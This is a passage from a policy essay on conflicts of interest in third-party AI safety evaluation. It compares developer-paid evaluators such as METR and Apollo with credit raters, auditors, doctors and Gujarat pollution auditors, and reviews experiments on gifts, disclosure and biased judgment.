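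Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, accepts that ratings rose but suggests that an issuer may share more private information with an agency it has a contract with, and that some companies may be safer than they look from outside. If the higher ratings were only favours, ratings should have become worse at predicting default. Bonsall found instead that the default predictions of agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors.

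Both explanations could be partly right, because an agency can learn more about a company and still round its rating up. Bonsall's result is a reason not to ban developers' fees without replacing the access that comes with them. But the benefit Bonsall describes comes from the information, which a law could require developers to share with evaluators no matter who pays them.

### Doctors and drug companies

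The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and wilfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for business that a federal health programme pays for. Such business includes prescriptions for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The statute applies to private doctors because their decisions commit public money.

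The statute can cover payments that are partly for real work. In *United States v. Greber* (1985), a laboratory that monitored patients' hearts paid doctors "interpretation fees" and argued that these were for work the doctors had done. The appeals court held that the payments were illegal if even one of their purposes was to win future referrals. A developer's fee to an evaluator can also have mixed purposes. Applied strictly, the *Greber* test would make ordinary consulting risky for doctors, so federal regulations protect contracts that meet certain conditions, including pay that matches the market rate and does not depend on how much business the doctor sends the payer. The equivalent for an evaluator would be a fee fixed before testing and owed whatever the result.

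Drug companies can still buy doctors lunch. Since 2009, their trade association's voluntary code has barred branded pens and mugs but allowed modest meals alongside a presentation about a drug. A 2010 law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. The law originally exempted items worth less than $10, unless a doctor received more than $100 worth from one company in a year. Both limits rise with inflation.

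The database let researchers study whether doctors who accept meals prescribe differently. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar, Tseng and colleagues (2016) matched the reports for August to December 2013 with Medicare prescriptions for all of that year. They studied four heavily promoted brand-name drugs and about 280,000 doctors who prescribed drugs of the same types. Meals made up 95% of the payments connected with the four drugs and were worth less than $20 on average.

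Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of the drugs prescribed it more than doctors who had received none. The odds ratio in the table compares the two groups' odds of prescribing the promoted drug rather than an alternative of the same type, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Promoted drug | Average share of prescriptions of its type | Odds ratio for doctors with one meal |
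|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor), for cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic), for blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 |
| Olmesartan (Benicar), for blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), for depression | 0.6% | 2.18 |

The largest ratio was for desvenlafaxine, which doctors rarely prescribed. The ratios imply a rise from the average share of 0.6% to about 1.3% for desvenlafaxine, and from 8.8% to about 10% for rosuvastatin. Doctors who had more meals, or meals worth more than $20, prescribed the drugs at even higher rates.

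None of this proves that the meals changed what doctors prescribed. Sales representatives may take lunch to doctors who already like their product, and doctors with an interest in a drug may be more willing to attend. Heavier prescribers would then also get more meals, so the pattern for repeated meals doesn't prove that meals affect prescribing either. The prescriptions also covered all of 2013, so some must have come before the meal and can't have resulted from it.

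Better evidence comes from hospitals that changed their rules. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang, Steinhart and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 academic medical centres that restricted visits and gifts from sales representatives. It compared doctors there with similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the change. The promoted drugs' average share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points, from about 19%. The study suggests that drug marketing influences doctors, but it can't separate the effect of a free lunch from that of the sales talk that came with it.

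### Small gifts and large fees

Credit rating rules allow an issuer to pay for its rating but limit what the analyst may accept at a meeting to $25. If the rating fee were $200,000, for example, it would be 8,000 times that limit. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, similarly limits what they may give a customer's employees in connection with the employer's business. In February 2026 the SEC allowed FINRA to raise the limit from $100 to $300 per person per year, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Approves Amendments to FINRA's Gifts Rule* (2026). The rule's title, "Influencing or Rewarding Employees of Others", covers both bribes and gratuities.

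It is sensible to treat a gift more strictly than a fee because a gift goes directly to the person who makes the judgment, often without the employer's knowledge. A fee goes to the firm, which records it and needs income to pay its staff. If an analyst has no part in negotiating the fee and earns the same salary whatever the rating, the fee may have little influence on the analyst's work.

But managers know which clients pay well, and they decide who works on each account and who gets promoted. S&P's ratings rose after 1974 although issuers paid the agency rather than its analysts. A gift limit does not address that kind of influence, just as Iowa's tipping law did not cover tips to employers.

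Gift limits are still worth having, since they impose little burden and stop developers from bypassing the evaluation firm to influence its staff with gifts. But readers of a safety report may take a strict gift policy as proof that the evaluator is independent, even when it gets most of its income from the developer.

### Reputation, lawsuits and inspection

Defenders of these arrangements reply that a checker's main asset is its good name. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that an accounting firm would lose far more if people thought it would cover up fraud than it could earn from one client in two years. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) similarly argues that transparency and reputation make the ratings issuers pay for strong signals, even in uncertain times.

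The argument depends on how much of a checker's income comes from one client. Suppose a client supplies a share s of a firm's revenue and will leave if it gets a bad report. Suppose also that a lenient report has a chance p of coming to light, which would ruin the firm. An honest report costs the firm s of its revenue, and a lenient one costs it p on average, so reputation favours honesty only if

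p > s.

A rating agency whose largest client is just under the 10% cap has reason to stay honest if the risk of exposure is at least one in 10. An AI evaluator with three clients that pay it equal amounts would have that reason only if the risk were above one in three. The threshold is lower if clients often stay after a bad report. But exposure is less likely if the evidence behind an assessment is confidential, as it often is in AI.

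The Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, as Easterbrook's reasoning would predict, but the prospect of ruin hadn't prevented the scandal. One likely reason is that a partner whose career depends on a single large client has more to lose from an honest report than the firm as a whole does. On credit ratings, *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes the reputation argument but cites several studies in which the payment model affected the level of ratings.

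The law also gives auditors duties that override the client's wishes. Under § 78j–1, if an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management won't deal with it, the auditor must report to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC itself, even if it resigns. Private parties can't sue the auditor over what that report says, but shareholders can sue an auditor that knowingly approved false accounts. AI evaluators have no comparable duty to report a developer to a regulator, and it is much less clear who could sue them over a careless report.

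Inspection may be the strongest of these restraints, because it can expose bad work without waiting for a disaster. The PCAOB reviews audits, and the SEC must examine credit rating agencies every year and publish a summary of its findings, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. Inspection can also help auditors resist pressure, since they can tell a demanding client that the regulator may review the file. KPMG's response to poor results shows that firms take inspections seriously, but also that some will cheat on them. AI evaluators have no such inspector yet, though Brundage and colleagues propose one similar to the PCAOB.

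Inspectors' standards can also loosen over time. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule requiring the largest accounting firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In June 2026, before the rule had taken effect, it proposed dropping that requirement (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted for a package of amendments easing the rule (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the amendments in November, and the eased rule takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

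## Experiments on gifts, payment and biased judgment

The studies of doctors' meals and bond ratings could not fully rule out other explanations. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who gets the payment. The experiment closest to AI auditing took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed how pollution auditors were selected and paid.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

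In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to send the state's regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its water and air. Under the rules, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

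Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old system and 233 followed new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each plant in the second group an auditor it had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings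 matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect a check. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose that range, because the plant would pass and the reading wouldn't look suspiciously low.

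Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 percentage points more readings as within the limit than the colleges did. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, a fall of 81%. Better auditors joining the experiment can't explain this, because some firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules.

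About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of that figure, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to bring severe penalties on a plant slightly over the limit. Honest evaluations of AI models might also have little effect if no regulator or customer acts on them.

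### Why the parts of the Gujarat reform are hard to separate

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the comparison can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract work, even if a central fund paid the fees. If nobody repeated the measurements, an assigned auditor could take the flat fee, make up the numbers and accept a side payment from the plant. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of testing, honest auditors would lose money.

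There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group had been falling through 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay had an effect, but the researchers did not randomize the start date, so something else may have changed with the new year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their plants.

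Higher pay alone is a less likely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than not doing it. An auditor who wanted only money would have kept the higher fee and continued to invent readings.

A pooled fund for AI audits would therefore copy only one part of what worked in Gujarat. Another part, repeat measurement, would be harder to copy in full. Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and compare scores, much as the colleges measured the same chimney. But such comparisons can't settle whether a developer's argument for releasing the model is convincing, because there is no agreed measure of how convincing an argument is.

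Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was $7,300. They caution that the trial lasted only two years, and that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Gifts that come with no deal

Auditors under Gujarat's old system had an obvious financial reason to please the plants. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) tested whether a gift can sway someone who has no such reason. The study had 740 participants, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. They made decisions that affected other people, and someone with an interest in the outcome could give them a small gift. The gift gave them no information about which option was better, and they gained nothing further by favouring the giver.

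In Malmendier and Schmidt's 2012 working paper, participants strongly favoured the giver of a gift even though they understood what the gift was for. The effect was especially strong when a third party bore the cost. An evaluator is in that position when their leniency would harm the public rather than their own employer.

Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) found that decision-makers responded strongly and negatively to people who could have given them a gift but didn't. If some developers send gifts to evaluators, others may therefore feel pressure to do the same, and a ban would protect them from it. Malmendier and Schmidt also found that paying decision-makers for good decisions reduced the influence of gifts, but that the possibility of such pay backfired when nobody provided it.

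Neither disclosing the gifts nor limiting their size did much to reduce their effect. This casts doubt on the assumption behind rules such as the $20 federal exception, that a small enough gift is harmless. But a gift of a few dollars may matter less to a well-paid evaluator than to a student, for whom it is a noticeable part of the pay for a laboratory session.

Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and Roel van Veldhuizen reached a different conclusion about gratitude. In their experiment, two writers could bribe a judge whose task was to pick the better joke. When judges could keep only the winner's bribe, nearly all of them chose the writer who offered more, according to a press release from Carnegie Mellon University. When they could keep both bribes, the better joke won 84% of the time, and judges overwhelmingly chose it even when its writer had offered less. Saccardo inferred that judges who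 could keep only the winner's bribe had wanted the money and were not returning a favour.

The two results may be compatible. A judge who keeps bribes from both writers may feel grateful to both, so the feelings could cancel out, whereas nothing offsets a gift from one side. The gift experiment is the closer match for evaluators, who usually assess one developer at a time. The joke contest is more informative about fees, and it supports paying evaluators the same amount whatever they conclude.

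### Bias that people don't notice

Most legal penalties are based on the assumption that a biased person knows about the bias and could stop it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested this assumption.

One of them tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. They also tended to value the company's position more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

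The eight-point gap is modest, but it appeared even though nobody paid these auditors to favour anyone and the client was fictional. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

The evidence about private beliefs comes from the other two experiments, which used members of the public and students. In one, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. After giving public advice, each agent wrote a confidential valuation. Agents earned a $3 bonus if that valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

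The agents had good reason to set aside their loyalties at this point, but their valuations still favored their own side. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee were biased.

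In the last experiment, another 112 people did the same task, and every agent received a flat fee. Some agents never met their clients, while others first chatted with them about hobbies and home towns. The bias reappeared, and chatting made no significant difference. Of the agents, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

The agents may have privately known better and just wanted to be consistent with what they had said in public. Moore and colleagues accept this alternative explanation, though they expect the same pressure to be stronger on working professionals. The agents were also open advocates, which an independent evaluator is not supposed to be. They are more like a specialist who reviews a model after helping the developer test it, and a flat fee would not remove bias from having been on the developer's side.

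In an earlier theoretical article, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues similarly argued that professionals often don't realize how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If they are right, a heavier penalty for corruption will deter people who knowingly sell their verdicts but have much less effect on everyone else. A gift ban or separation of roles works on both groups because it doesn't rely on people noticing their own bias.

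### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that telling readers about a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can leave them worse off.

In the experiment, 147 students played a guessing game with six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw the jar for about 10 seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half the groups with this conflict disclosed it in bold type under the advice. The averages below are from the dissertation version, Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

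| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who expect readers to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4.

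Oddly, an undisclosed conflict did the estimators in the coin experiment no harm. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice moved their guesses closer to the true values. Under disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were further off because they were more scattered. The fall in earnings was only marginally significant (p = 0.052).

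A follow-up with 261 people addressed several of these problems. Participants estimated the sale prices of four houses, which people judge better than the value of coins. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Advisers also had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested about $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to help them. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings in much the same way as in the coin experiment.

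*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later paper by the same three researchers, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, supports both explanations for the exaggeration. Other laboratories have had mixed results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker acknowledge that some experiments find disclosure less harmful when there is feedback, punishment or a professional norm against bias. They reply that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in this dispute, but the reply fits AI evaluation fairly well, since a reader who learns that a developer paid for a report cannot tell whether the payment affected it.

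In these experiments, people who received a disclosure could respond only by discounting the advice. A regulator that receives a list of payments can do more, such as fining the developer or ordering a second evaluation. A register of payments could therefore make a gift ban easier to enforce, even if disclosing payments in a safety report doesn't help its readers.

### Payment before and after a decision

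These experiments suggest that money can influence judgment without the deal that bribery law requires. The gifts in *You Owe Me* came without one.

One part of the company-sale experiment tested something very close to a reward given afterwards. Some agents received a small basic payment, and after the negotiation their client could choose to give them "future business" worth up to $10. Nobody had promised it, and giving more cost the client nothing.

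In their public advice, only 17% of the agents who could hope for this reward approved the client's valuation as it stood, compared with 50% of agents on a flat fee. About 56% of those hoping for the reward advised a change in the client's favour, telling the client to demand more (or, for buyers, to offer less), compared with 28% of those on a flat fee. An evaluator hoping for another contract could behave in the same way without anyone discussing it.

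This is weak evidence on its own. The experiment had only 56 agents across three payment schemes. Moore and colleagues describe the difference in approvals as significant, but their chi-squared statistic of 4.89, with two degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The prospect of future business also had no clear effect on the agents' private valuations.

The Gujarat trial supports the same conclusion with much larger numbers, although it didn't isolate this effect. Under the old system, a plant could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Random assignment removed that reward because the plant no longer chose its auditor. So a rule on evaluators should address whether the developer can decide, after seeing the report, what the evaluator gets next. Fixing the fee in advance doesn't settle who decides on the next contract.

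None of these experiments tested a surprise gift with no future dealings between the parties. A ban on one-off rewards to people who will never evaluate the developer again would therefore have to be justified by the other reasons for gratuity laws, such as appearance.

### Students, professionals and reputations

Most of these results come from people playing for a few dollars, with no career at risk. Moore and colleagues consider the lack of punishment for fraud perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to professionals. An AI evaluator caught slanting a report could lose its funders, staff and standing with governments. But it could also have more to gain from slanting one, since a developer's contract may be worth far more than a $10 reward.

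Moore and colleagues argue that the threat of a client's displeasure outweighs that of a lawsuit or scandal, because the displeasure is immediate and certain, while a lawsuit or scandal is remote and may never come. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later paper on disclosure, cites research showing that doctors consider gifts from drug companies less influential than patients do, which suggests that experience doesn't cure the problem.

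The Gujarat auditors are the best test because they were certified professionals doing their ordinary work, and they could lose their licences. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and they expect reputation to work better as a check on auditors in markets with only a few firms, which would include AI evaluation. But auditors could also attract business by becoming known among plants for leniency. The regulator already thought the reports were too unreliable to use, so one more false report did an auditor little harm.

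AI evaluators have two audiences as well. The public and governments want a strict evaluator, while a developer deciding which evaluators get access may prefer a lenient one. Developers see how an evaluator behaves during testing, and they can compare its report with what they know about the model. Outsiders mostly see the published conclusion, so a reputation for leniency could spread among developers long before outsiders heard of it.

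## What AI evaluators accept from developers, and the rules they set themselves

METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known AI evaluators, have both published voluntary rules on what they will accept from developers. METR refuses developers' money but uses a lot of their computing for free. Apollo asks developers to pay for its work but refuses separate grants and investments from them.

### Free tokens at METR and fees at Apollo

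| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | Takes none | Generally asks for fair market value, and refuses fees that depend on the result |
| Other money from developers | Takes none | Refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Donations from developers' staff | Refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies | Not covered by its four published rules |
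| Free use of models | Accepts it for evaluations, research and engineering | Not covered by its four published rules |
| Staff with a conflict | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Takes anyone with a financial interest in the developer off that evaluation |

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals, along with some money from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. According to *Why donate?*, METR turns away gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. In an earlier fundraising discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to gifts from developers' employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. That ceiling is far above the 10% limit on what a credit rating agency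 may earn from one client.

Refusing money removes a developer's easiest way to reward a lenient report, which is to raise the evaluator's fee. METR also says independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising. The policy has a drawback, though. METR said in the same fundraising discussion that its main constraint was hiring, and that it was competing for researchers with developers whose pay offers were rising sharply.

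The free computing comes as tokens, the small pieces of text in which developers measure and price model use. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if METR paid the normal price, its donors' money would go to the company being evaluated. Free tokens for the test itself are much like the sample a toy manufacturer sends to a safety laboratory.

Tokens for METR's other research are harder to defend, because they save it money on work unrelated to testing that developer. METR listed them among its conflicting incentives. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that tokens are the main thing developers sell, and estimates that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if it resold them. Gyges is sure it would never do so. The tokens go to the organization rather than to its staff, so they are closer to a research grant than to a personal gift such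 as a watch. METR could answer much of this objection by publishing the value of what each developer gives it.

Apollo charges for evaluations because it thinks evaluation should grow into an ordinary industry whose workers get paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes charging as a temporary arrangement until other ways of paying are ready. A market price also makes an improper payment easier to notice. If similar tests usually cost $200,000 and one developer pays $600,000, someone reading the accounts can ask why, whereas a donation has no normal size. Apollo's rule against separate grants stops a developer from topping up a fixed fee. The rule also covers organizations that Apollo expects to evaluate, so a developer can't give the grant first and order the evaluation later. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent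 its results.

Apollo's rule on results covers the fee for the current job but not the next contract. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer would renew a $200,000 contract with a probability of 90% after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one. The mild report is then worth

(0.9 − 0.6) × $200,000 = $60,000

to the evaluator, even though the current fee is the same either way. None of Apollo's four rules limits how much of its income may come from one developer, so they don't limit the size of this incentive.

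### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that governments place in banks. The first firm Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose staff will attack new models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether the models pursue unintended aims. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, but said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that neither source exists yet.

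Accenture's annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of it. Defenders of auditors argue that such a large firm has little reason to risk its reputation for one client. But Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That could make it stricter, since it wants a tool that works, or more lenient, since a finding that Anthropic's models are unsafe would raise questions about its own use of them. A ban on gifts would not address this conflict, because it arises from Accenture being Anthropic's customer.

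Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR was getting employee-like access too. Six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and that Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

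Anthropic also announced conditions for independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition apart from its free tokens. The operational condition is harder to meet for anyone who works on a developer's computers in its building, because Anthropic can take back the desk and laptop it lends. Both have little value as gifts, and it is reasonable to keep company secrets on company machines.

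OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its own arrangements in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It named four assessors, which are METR; Apollo; Transluce, a nonprofit that relies on donations and foundation money; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a report published in May doesn't help a customer choosing a model in March. If the assessors follow their own policies, METR will do this work unpaid and Apollo will generally expect a fee.

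### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, published on November 5, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

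METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because, according to a notice at the top, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its conclusions freely, but the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

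According to METR, Anthropic said it removed the material because it was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and people who worry about a race between developers might even welcome it. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and no outside body can check the removed evidence the way the PCAOB checks auditors' files.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed cuts, because readers know roughly where the gaps are. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted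 nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic also influenced the scope of the November work. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic wasn't responding to a bad result, but dropping the check meant that outsiders never got an answer to the question.

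A redaction makes inducements harder to detect, because an outsider who can't see the evidence can't tell whether a judgment is sound or too generous to the developer. The redaction isn't itself an inducement, since the evaluator gains nothing from it. In this case it also isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred, because a finding that its progress had doubled could impress investors and alarm regulators.

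### Access, jobs, shares and friendships

Access to models and staff is probably the most valuable thing a developer gives an evaluator. The calculation that put a price on a mild report also works if another year inside the company replaces the $200,000 contract, and an evaluator that refuses fees still benefits just as much from access. Access may be worth more to METR than to most evaluators, since six people are about a sixth of its staff of roughly 35.

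METR said in its November report that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators often relied on developers' goodwill for access. They add that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Several contributors to their paper work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which face this pressure themselves.

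A developer can also offer an evaluator's staff a job. One member of METR's team for the November report had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The federal ethics rules are stricter, because they require officials to stop working on matters involving a company before they look for a job there. METR's solution kept an expert on the project, but a reviewer can correct bias in what the person wrote more easily than notice questions the person failed to raise.

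A ban on job offers would do little to stop evaluators from hoping for jobs at developers. Developers pay much more than nonprofits, and any good evaluator knows that a developer may have a job for them next year. The KPMG case showed that people can act on such a hope without an offer. People also move from developers to evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and developers and safety officials argue that former developer employees are well suited to the work.

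Former employees may still own shares in the developer they left. Rules about shares are simpler to write because a person either owns them or doesn't. Anthropic's conditions exclude evaluators with equity in the company they assess, and Apollo removes people with a financial interest. Neither rule as written covers shares in a rival, although a harsh report on one developer can help another.

Friendships and marriages are the hardest ties to regulate. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.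 A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Nothing suggests that the seat was a reward, but the reply addresses only timing, and gratuity law exists because later benefits can also matter.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has tried to write common rules. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent in about 19 pages. Evaluators fill in a checklist at the end, and METR has done so for its reports. When a post criticized the forum's members for their ties to the industry, people involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. The blogger and researcher Joe Bak-Coleman then reviewed the standard's conflict-of-interest clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found large gaps.

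| Clause of AEF-1 | What it asks for | The gap Bak-Coleman sees |
|---|---|---|
| § 2.2, control | The developer did not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" | A rival developer may have that control |
| § 2.4, conflicts in general | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The checklist has no specific question about many relatives, friends and colleagues |
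| § 2.4(3), equity | Disclosure of equity stakes, including a rival developer's stake in the evaluator | A rival's stake need only be disclosed |
| § 2.4(5), employment | Whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

The criticism of the employment question is correct, because "simultaneously" excludes recent jobs and pending offers. METR could accurately answer "No" for its November report even though a member of its team had been discussing a role at Anthropic. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about interests from the 48 months before submission.

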